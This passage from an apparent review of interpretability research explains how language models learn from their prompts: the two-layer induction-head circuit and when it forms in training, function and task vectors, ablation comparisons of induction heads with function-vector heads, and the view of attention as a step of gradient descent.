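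A model can thus complete a task it has never seen without learning any new mapping from its prompt. The same may be true of Niu and colleagues' random-token tasks. The sequences were new to the models, but the models may have seen the pattern "return the middle item" many times with other words. Whether this counts as recognising a task or learning one depends on how broadly one defines a task.

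## Induction heads: how they work and when they form

Of all the ways a model uses its prompt, copying is the one that researchers can explain best. When a text contains the tokens A B and A later comes up again, B is a good guess for what follows:

A B … A → B

A model can complete the "Tess Orlo" sentence using an *induction head*, an attention head that finds the earlier A and copies the B that followed it. This rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it also works on names and word pairs that never occurred in training.

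### The two-head circuit

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Take the four tokens A B C A, with the model about to predict the fifth. The circuit works in five steps:

1. At every position, a *previous-token head* attends to the position just before. At position 2, it attends to the first A.
2. The previous-token head copies what it finds into the residual stream. Position 2 now holds "B" and also "preceded by A", while position 3 holds "C" and "preceded by B".
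3. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A computes its query from the current token, so it is looking for "preceded by A". It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.
4. The query matches the key at position 2, so the induction head attends to B.
5. The induction head copies B's identity into the stream at the last position, which raises the logit of B.

The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends only on what the stream holds at the attending position and the position it might attend to. In the first layer, the stream at position 2 holds only B's embedding, which is the same whatever token came before it, so a first-layer head cannot detect that this B followed an A. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) notes that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if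 it is exponentially wider.

There is at least one other way to build the circuit. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report evidence that GPT-2 has heads that work with positions. The earlier head, at the second A, attends to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to B. This version also needs two layers.

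Large models are too complicated for researchers to identify this circuit from the weights, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior. The researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens, then repeat it. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (*prefix matching*) and raise that token's logit (*copying*). Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the repeat by knowing which words usually go together.

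The *prefix-matching score* turns the attention part of this test into a number. For a random sequence of n tokens shown twice,

score = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − n + 1), for i = n + 1 to 2n

where α(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head at position i gives to position j. With n = 4, the model might see P Q R S P Q R S. At position 5, the second P, the formula counts the attention to position 2, which is the first Q. A perfect induction head scores 1. With n = 50, the length that Aoyama and colleagues use, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

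The prefix-matching score only measures where a head attends. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. It attended to the right places, but other layers probably had to process its output.

### The change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed one training run for each of 34 transformers. The smallest had a single layer and the largest had 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference (loss at token 50 minus loss at token 500) rose suddenly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from below 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. Before the rise, a model's typical probability for the right token was at most 1.2 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. Afterwards, it was about 1.5 times as high.

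Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same period. The training loss, which normally falls more and more slowly, briefly fell faster, leaving a bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues found no other bump like it during training. The one-layer models had no bump, never formed induction heads and gained little on the token-loss difference. This was abrupt learning rather than grokking, since the models never saw the same text twice.

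The changes in individual predictions also point to copying. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying would produce this mistake, but a general improvement in language would not.

Still, Olsson and colleagues point out that larger models have room for many other pairs of cooperating heads, which could have formed in the same period and contributed to in-context learning. It is also less certain that the change was sudden in the larger models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 for each small model. Most of these checkpoints were saved each time the number of training steps doubled, so the period from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens covers only about one interval between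 checkpoints.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the team changed the architecture so that a head could form one without help from an earlier layer. They mixed each key with the key before it:

new k_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1)

Each head learned its own s, between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A, the key at position 2 now contains some information about A, which a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, as measured by the token-loss difference, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that one-layer models had been unable to match on the preceding token. The experiment covered only models with one or two layers, so it provides little evidence about large ones.

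The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Disabling any one of most other heads increased that difference. This doesn't mean those heads were harmful, because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context, and context makes more of a difference when an ablation damages the general knowledge.

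The team did not run ablations on their larger series of models, because the cost grows faster than the size of the model. They rate their evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They account for some of the token-loss difference | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
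| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The small models had at most six layers, or about 42 million parameters outside the embeddings. For larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, the claim that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference is based on changes that coincide during training and on the larger models' resemblance to the small ones.

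That resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. The token-loss difference settled at about 0.4 in models of every size, from two layers to forty, because larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Since the measure is about the same for a tiny model and one with 13 billion parameters, it would probably not reveal a change of mechanism between them either. Olsson and colleagues similarly say that their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is stronger at the moment of the change than at the end of training, since much else in the model may change while the measure stays constant.

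The team suspected that induction heads in large models also find an earlier token *similar* to the current one and predict something similar to what followed it. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the head with the low copying score attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another head handled lines of invented text in which the label depended on the kinds of words, such as a month followed by an animal. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right kind. Both heads also passed the prefix-matching test on random tokens. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way. The team's main evidence uses the token-loss difference, so it leaves open whether induction heads also produce few-shot accuracy.

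### How the circuit comes together

Smaller experiments show why the circuit might appear so suddenly. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences made from two or three distinct symbols. Each symbol depended only on the one before it, according to probabilities drawn afresh for each sequence, so the network had to infer those probabilities from the sequence itself.

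Suppose that there are three symbols and the sequence so far is 1 2 1 2 1 3 1. The best prediction uses counts of pairs. If the current symbol i has been followed N_i times by some symbol, and c_ij of those times by j, then with k symbols

P(next is j) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

Symbol 1 has been followed by 2 twice and by 3 once. This gives 2 a probability of 3/6, 3 a probability of 2/6, and 1 a probability of 1/6. A simpler strategy that counts single symbols would favour 1, which makes up four of the seven symbols, even though 1 has never followed itself.

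The networks learned in three stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. They soon moved to counting single symbols, and their loss stayed almost level for a long time. Then it dropped quickly as they switched to counting pairs. By then the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second attended to every position immediately after an earlier copy of the current symbol. One-layer networks never made this switch. When each symbol depended on the previous two, the networks went through four stages and needed more than one head per layer to reach the last.

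The simpler strategy may have slowed the networks' learning. Edelman and colleagues also trained networks on sequences in which counting single symbols was useless. These networks learned to count pairs much sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The comparison is imperfect because the sequences differed in other ways too, but it suggests that a partial solution can delay a better one rather than lead to it.

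The two layers also depend on each other during training. The team calculated the first training steps by hand for a simplified version of the network. The first step pushes the second layer towards matching each symbol with itself, but the first layer gets no useful signal and mostly learns to look at the current position. Training favours looking back by one position only at the next step, once the second layer is partly right. The calculation also predicts that the first layer will briefly give extra weight to looking back three or five positions, which doesn't help with the task. The team saw the same pattern in ordinary transformers shortly before their induction heads formed. The evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in those transformers.

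Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used experiments to separate the parts of the circuit. They showed two-layer transformers two labelled images of handwritten characters, then another example of one of the two characters, which the network had to label. Because the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, the network could find the answer only in the context. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a while because the network had learned to choose one of the two labels shown, but not which was correct. Accuracy then rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed, and the network handled new characters equally well.

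To find out what the network had been waiting for, the team used a method they call *clamping*. They fixed some of the network's activations at the correct values from the start of training, so that it only had to learn the rest. The reasoning is easiest to follow with single numbers. Suppose a network's output is the product abc and the target is 1, with loss ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to

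bc(1 − abc)

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, a hardly moves at first because bc is only 0.01, and b and c hardly move for the same reason. As all three grow, each speeds up the others, so the loss stays flat and then drops. If b and c are fixed at 1, the rate for a is 1 − a, and the loss falls smoothly from the beginning.

The real network behaved in much the same way. In these experiments, it had just one working head in the second layer. "Matching" is how that head decides where to attend, and "copying" is how it passes on the label:

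| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | nearly smooth |
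| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | smooth |

So the sudden drop does not require any single part to appear suddenly. Matching and copying each improve steadily once the rest is in place, but in normal training each is delayed by the others. Earlier explanations focused on the previous-token head and matching, and treated copying as easy. Singh and colleagues found that copying can also cause the delay. Increasing the number of characters slowed only the learning of matching, while increasing the number of labels slowed only the learning of copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they did not test this.

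Their ordinary networks, with all eight heads in the second layer, had redundant heads that could not be identified by disabling one head at a time. Disabling the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and disabling any other single head made almost no difference. Yet the strongest head could reach 98 per cent accuracy on its own, and so could the other seven together. Networks with a single head in the second layer also learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads seem to speed up training even though the finished network doesn't need them.

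In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analyse the previous-token head mathematically, calling it a *copy head*. They consider a single attention head that has to output the previous token at every position, and calculate which attention pattern is best overall, given the training data and a preference for small weights. The two main candidates are attending equally to all positions and attending only to the previous one.

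With the standard softmax, these are two separate optima. Equal attention is better with little training data, and attending to the previous token is better with a lot. At about 300 training sequences in the main example, the best solution jumps from one to the other, and the loss drops with it. For sequences of length L, the amount of data needed for this jump grows roughly as L ln²(L). In *linear attention*, a variant without the softmax, the head first learns to attend to everything equally, then shifts gradually towards the previous token as the data increase. Networks trained in the usual way closely followed both predictions.

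Each point on this theory's curve is a separate network trained on a different amount of data, so a jump in the curve does not show that any one network changes suddenly during training. The theory also covers only one head in one layer, with random tokens and the right answer supplied at every position. It does suggest that the softmax contributes to the suddenness, a contribution that Singh and colleagues' explanation does not require. The two explanations are compatible because this theory is about which solution is best, while Singh and colleagues' is about how fast training reaches it.

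### Predicting when induction heads form

Even if the change is sudden, its timing may be predictable. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context length C (tokens per sequence). They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they plotted the best prefix-matching score during training, fitted three straight lines to the curve, and took the first bend as the point when induction heads formed.

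Across the 35 models in which induction heads formed, the number of training tokens N needed to reach that point was approximately

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

An update uses B × C tokens, so the number of updates U is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The Pythia models used a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, which make the two powers about 78.8 and 18.1. Multiplying these by the constant e^13.26, or about 574,000, gives about 0.82 billion tokens. Each update uses about 2.1 million tokens, so induction heads should begin to form after about 390 updates. That is within the first 0.3 per cent of Pythia's training, and well before the period that Olsson and colleagues identified in their own models. OLMo can't be used to study this because, according to Aoyama and colleagues, its first checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens.

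With larger batches, induction heads therefore form earlier when measured in updates but later when measured in tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed by about 23 per cent and raises the number of tokens by about 55 per cent. Doubling the context length cuts the updates by about 35 per cent and raises the tokens by about 30 per cent.

The correlation between predicted and observed tokens was 0.986, but this overstates how well the formula works. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B × C, which varied from about 500 to 2 million, so even a formula that predicted the same number of updates for every model would get much of the variation in tokens right. A better test is to fit the formula to four fifths of the models and predict the number of updates for the rest. In this test, the formula usually explained between 80 and 90 per cent of the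 variance, which is still very good with only two inputs. The team also repeated six settings with three seeds each, and the timing varied little.

Model size made no detectable difference to the number of updates needed (p = 0.966), which fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that the change came at a similar point in models of very different sizes. A modest effect is still possible, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for a tenfold increase in model size runs from about 26 per cent fewer updates to 33 per cent more. Above 350 million parameters, the evidence comes only from Pythia models, which all used the same batch size and context length.

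The formula may not carry over to other training set-ups. Olsson and colleagues' small models used about a million tokens per update and a context length of 8,192. The formula predicts that such models form induction heads at less than 0.4 billion tokens, but Aoyama and colleagues interpret them as having done so at 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap may be due to how each team defined the point of formation. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was still rising over the small models' first 1.5 billion tokens, which would have slowed early learning. Their context was also four times longer than any used to fit the formula.

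The training text also matters, because copying helps a model predict text only when word pairs recur. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads never formed with a context of 16 tokens or fewer. The researchers then fixed the context length and varied how many passages contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, induction heads became stronger and formed faster once they had started, but they did not start forming significantly earlier or later. None formed when only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeated pair.

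Two properties of the text turned out to be important. *Frequency* is how often a token that began an earlier pair comes up again, as when A returns after A B. *Reliability* is how often B then follows. The team trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, and found that induction heads formed if reliability was above roughly

0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, even though 9 per cent of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because, when reliability is 0.1, copying the token that came next last time would be wrong nine times out of ten.

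Repetition alone was not enough for induction heads to form. In a further set of artificial languages, they did not form when each word was independent of the one before, even with a frequency and reliability of 0.9. Two other features of natural language, categories of similar words and a few very common words among many rare ones, mattered only close to the boundary. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the language that had both features.

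Aoyama and colleagues cite another team's study of a pure recall task in which longer contexts delayed learning because the network had more wrong positions to attend to. In ordinary text, this seems to matter less than the extra repetition and tokens per update that longer contexts provide. Forming induction heads in fewer updates does not always produce a better model. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed budget of a billion tokens, larger batches reduced the number of updates needed to form induction heads, but the final validation loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger sizes.

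## Which attention heads carry few-shot learning

Induction heads can complete a name that has already come up, but a model cannot solve every few-shot task by copying. Take this prompt:

big → small, early → late, hot → cold, full →

The answer, "empty", isn't in the prompt, so a model has to infer from the examples that the task is to name opposites, then apply this to "full". In 2023, two teams independently found that models encode the task in a form that researchers can extract from one prompt and insert into another.

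### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads. For antonyms, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten pairs of opposites and a new query. Record every head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
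2. Take similar prompts and shuffle the answers, so that "big" might go with "late" and "hot" with "small". The examples no longer show what the task is, and the model is less likely to answer correctly.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much more likely the right answer becomes:

effect(h) = P(right answer, with h replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt as it is)

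The team repeated this for every head and averaged each head's effect over 18 tasks. Even the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05, so they combined the top ten. The sum of these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts is the *function vector* for antonyms. Adding it to the residual stream at the last token of another prompt, about a third of the way through the layers, should make the model produce an antonym there.

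Averaged over six tasks, including antonyms, the right answers rose as follows:

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

These figures cover only queries that the model could answer with ten proper examples, but the results for GPT-J were similar without this filter. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence with the meaning of a word, it gave the word's antonym 1.5 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 55 per cent of the time with it, for example by defining "credible" as "unbelievable".

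The vector does not contain the answer itself. A fixed shift that turned each word into its opposite would have to take "big" to "small" and "small" back to "big", which is possible only if the shift is zero. Adding the vector in the late layers also had little effect, which suggests that later layers still have to compute the particular antonym. However, function vectors had little effect on several tasks in GPT-J, including synonyms and sentiment.

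Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a different procedure that doesn't single out any heads. They gave the model some examples followed by a dummy query, and saved the whole residual-stream state at the final arrow at an intermediate layer. They then gave the model a new query with no examples and replaced its state at the arrow with the saved one. This kept about 80 to 90 per cent of normal few-shot accuracy, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without the saved state. When a prompt's examples showed one task and the saved state encoded another, the model mostly performed the task from the saved state. For instance, when the examples showed naming the next letter and the saved state encoded capitalising, the model capitalised 77 per cent of the time.

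Both teams tested simple tasks, and neither explained how the model computes the vector from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples and works like a single representative example. The method may also not work on every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that adding function vectors failed to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

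### Comparing the two kinds of head

The ten GPT-J heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, so Todd and colleagues tested them for prefix matching on repeated random tokens. Three of the ten scored between 0.31 and 0.56, but others with strong effects on few-shot prompts showed no induction pattern.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models: seven from the Pythia series, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score, based on prefix matching, and a function-vector score, based on Todd and colleagues' patching test. They classified the top 2 per cent on the first score as induction heads and the top 2 per cent on the second as function-vector heads, or about 20 of each in the largest models.

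Induction heads and function-vector heads had no overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked as high on function-vector score.

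This correlation makes simple ablations hard to interpret, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores may also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1 and 20 per cent of heads by score alone. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads reduced it even more. The difference between removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads shrank as they removed more heads, because the two sets overlapped more.

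They then repeated the ablations with *exclusion*, meaning that they left the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened as models grew. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

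The result for induction heads is more surprising than the result for function-vector heads. A head gets a high function-vector score by restoring right answers on few-shot prompts, so removing high-scoring heads should lower few-shot accuracy. But Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find the heads and 19 others to test the ablations, so the heads are at least not specific to the tasks used to find them. The exclusion of induction heads was also only partial, because a function-vector head just outside the top 2 per cent for induction still counted as a non-induction head, although it might do some induction.

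### Why the earlier evidence pointed to induction heads

Many researchers had taken the 2022 results of Olsson and colleagues to mean that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, including learning from worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons their results differ: how in-context learning is measured, the overlap between the two kinds of head, and the size of the models that researchers had studied most closely.

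Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure most important. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference, and Yin and Steinhardt's ablations with exclusion are consistent with their results on that measure. In the larger models, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, but removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. The 2022 results therefore hold for the token-loss difference, but it was a mistake to assume that a mechanism for predicting late tokens in ordinary text must also be what lets a model name antonyms after ten examples.

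The difference in measure can't explain every conflict, because some researchers had removed induction heads and measured few-shot accuracy directly.

### The case for induction heads

The strongest such evidence comes from Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, both larger than any model in Yin and Steinhardt's study. In one task, the model had to label a string of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as X H X H does, and "Bar" if the letters were random. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was:

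| Heads removed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| 1% with the highest induction scores | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| 1% at random, from the same layers | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| 3% with the highest induction scores | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| 3% at random, from the same layers | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Removing about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads lowered its accuracy by nearly 32 percentage points, which was most of its gain from the examples, since guessing would give 50 per cent. Induction heads also mattered for ordinary language tasks. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, removing the 1 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores cut Llama-3-8B's gain from ten examples by 64 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for random heads.

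In a narrower intervention, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in the top 1 per cent of heads reduced accuracy on the letter task to 65.3 per cent, nearly as far as removing those heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it usually reduced accuracy more than removing the heads. This is good evidence that the heads matter because of this attention pattern.

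However, neither experiment separates induction heads from function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt argue that earlier ablations probably removed heads that were both, and Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this. Blocking the attention pattern doesn't solve the problem, because it would disable function-vector heads too. In these prompts, a colon comes before each label, so the block stopped the final colon from attending to the earlier labels. Those labels are the answers in the examples, and function-vector heads get their information mainly from those answers.

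The choice of task may also explain part of the disagreement. A model can learn during pretraining that "empty" is the opposite of "full", but it can learn that a repeating string is called "Foo" only from the prompt. A sensible way to do this would be to find a similar earlier string and copy its label, so induction heads may be important for arbitrary labels even if models hardly need them for antonyms. Rerunning the letter tasks with the top function-vector heads left in place would help settle this. Crosbie and Shutova note that their ablations cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism.

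### How function-vector heads develop

A finished model that barely uses its induction heads for few-shot tasks may still have needed them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply and then levelled off. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training.

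Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training. As training continued, their induction scores fell and their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

They conjecture that a model first learns induction heads, the simpler mechanism, which then make the more complex function-vector heads easier to learn. The one-way change from induction heads to function-vector heads fits this conjecture. So does the timing of few-shot accuracy, which began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared and kept rising as function-vector heads developed. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every function-vector head has to start as an induction head.

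Yin and Steinhardt also consider a second conjecture, that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because the head also performs the other mechanism, and induction would not have helped it learn that mechanism. They think this fits the ablations less well, since heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores matter a great deal on their own. No one has tested either conjecture by intervening in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

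### Training a model to form induction heads

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention, encouraging induction during training. Their method, Bi-Induct, adds short copying exercises to ordinary pretraining text. Each exercise is 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Exercises preceded about half of the text samples at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two directions. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation with and without the exercises.

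The exercises made almost no difference on standard few-shot benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with them averaged 24.3, and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the results were similar at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters. It also predicted ordinary text better at every size, which is partly to be expected because the exercises replaced some natural text.

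Sabry and Belz conclude that Bi-Induct reliably increased induction activity without reliably improving few-shot performance. Their measurements support this better for the smaller models, where induction heads appeared in earlier layers with Bi-Induct and slightly more heads had positive scores. At 1 billion parameters, the largest size, the natural-text model had higher early peaks, and 12 of the heads they counted had positive induction scores, compared with 6 in the best Bi-Induct model. The results at that size therefore don't clearly show that more induction fails to improve few-shot performance.

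The team also removed the head with the highest induction score in every layer and measured the relative change in the score on Todd and colleagues' tasks. "Copying exercises" here means the version that repeated tokens in the original order:

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Copying exercises: induction heads removed | Copying exercises: random heads removed |
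|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads did more damage to the natural-text models. Sabry and Belz therefore distinguish a circuit that is present from one that is *load-bearing*, which the model's behaviour depends on. They suggest that the exercises produced several redundant induction heads, so losing one mattered less.

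The distinction is sound, but the evidence that the exercises made the models rely less on induction is weaker. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model improved its score by 17 per cent, so these measurements are noisy. The comparison also reverses at 0.5 billion parameters, where removing induction heads did 10.4 points more damage than removing random heads in the natural-text model and 14.1 points more in the model trained with exercises. The ablations also did not exclude function-vector heads, so they cannot show how much of the damage came from losing induction itself.

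Bi-Induct does not support the idea that more induction early in training improves few-shot learning, but it does not refute the stepping-stone conjecture. Ordinary text may already train copying enough for function-vector heads to develop. Random tokens may also be the wrong training data, since they never require a model to match words by meaning, a limitation Sabry and Belz acknowledge.

### Function vectors and the format of the prompt

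If a function vector encoded only the idea of an antonym, the same vector should appear however the prompt presents the task. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors still worked in 20 other prompt templates, but these mostly changed details such as the words and punctuation around each pair. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson made larger changes in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026). They presented seven relations, including antonyms and cause and effect, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

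Function vectors for the same relation pointed in nearly orthogonal directions for open and multiple-choice questions. Yet when the team patched activations from one format into another, they identified the same function-vector heads. The heads that cause the behaviour are therefore fairly stable across formats, even though the vectors they produce differ.

The team then searched for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and gave the head a high score if its outputs were similar for prompts that showed the same relation and different for prompts that did not. The summed outputs of the highest-scoring heads are *concept vectors*. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the two groups had little overlap. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads of each kind had none in common, and the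 top 100 of each kind had only six in common.

To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers used prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally preferred the French translation, and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 per cent. Antonym vectors from different formats changed this in different ways:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector: largest increase | Concept vector: largest increase |
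|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", by 56 points | "sweet", by 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", by 31 points | "sweet", by 54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, by 53 points | "sweet", by 35 points |

"Su" is the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", and answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with the bracket. The function vectors had captured the language or layout of their source prompts as well as the relation. Concept vectors were more consistent, but their effects were usually smaller across the tests. They also had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they could only strengthen a task already present in the prompt.

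A model can therefore represent the general idea of an antonym in heads that contribute little to its few-shot answers. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect a relation that function-vector heads then act on, or might be a separate backup circuit. They did not study how either kind of head develops during training, so it is unknown whether the more abstract representation forms before or after the one that drives few-shot answers.

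## In-context learning as gradient descent or Bayesian inference

In separate work, researchers study what algorithm components such as induction heads and function-vector heads carry out when a model learns from its prompt. The main proposals are gradient descent, with the worked examples as training data, and Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the examples to narrow down which of many familiar tasks the prompt belongs to. Either could be true alongside a correct account of the heads. For example, the network that adds by rotation can be described correctly both by that method and by the particular heads and neurons that carry it out.

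### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Most of the evidence for the gradient-descent account comes from small transformers trained only on regression. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced this set-up. Each prompt lists pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a vector of 20 random numbers and y_i is its dot product with a hidden weight vector w. The model must predict y for a new x. Every prompt uses a new w, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

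With single numbers instead of vectors, suppose we guess that y = Wx and measure the error of the guess over N examples as

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W x_i − y_i)²

If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η moves it to (η/N) Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for the query is then

prediction = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i x_query

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, pointed out that one attention head can compute exactly this sum if it has no softmax. Its query is x_query, its keys are the x_i and its values are the y_i, so each example contributes y_i multiplied by the match between x_i and x_query. The head's output matrix supplies the factor η/N. (Their version also carries a minus sign, which the model's last matrix removes.)

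For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the rule is to double, so the answer should be 6. The sum is (2×1 + 4×2) × 3 = 30. With a step size η of 0.4, the factor η/N is 0.2 and the prediction is 6, which is correct. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction is 3.

A second layer can take a second gradient descent step. The transformer's own weights stay fixed while the layers change the answers stored at each position. With η at 0.2, the first layer's guess is W = 1, which accounts for 1 of the first answer and 2 of the second. The layer subtracts these amounts from the stored answers, leaving 1 and 2. The next layer applies the same rule to what is left, which raises the prediction by 1.5, to 4.5.

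A construction like this shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression prompts, each with ten examples, and compared it with a constructed layer whose step size they tuned on 10,000 prompts. The two layers had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions, and both got worse by the same amount when the inputs were larger than in training. Their weights also matched once the researchers corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, and a layer that used the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. The match in weights is much better evidence than the match in outputs, since two different algorithms can give the same outputs.

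Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved why this happens. For normally distributed inputs, the linear attention layer with the lowest average loss takes one gradient step, with a separate step size for each direction in which the inputs vary. For single numbers with variance λ, their formula reduces to

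best step size = N / ((N + 2)λ)

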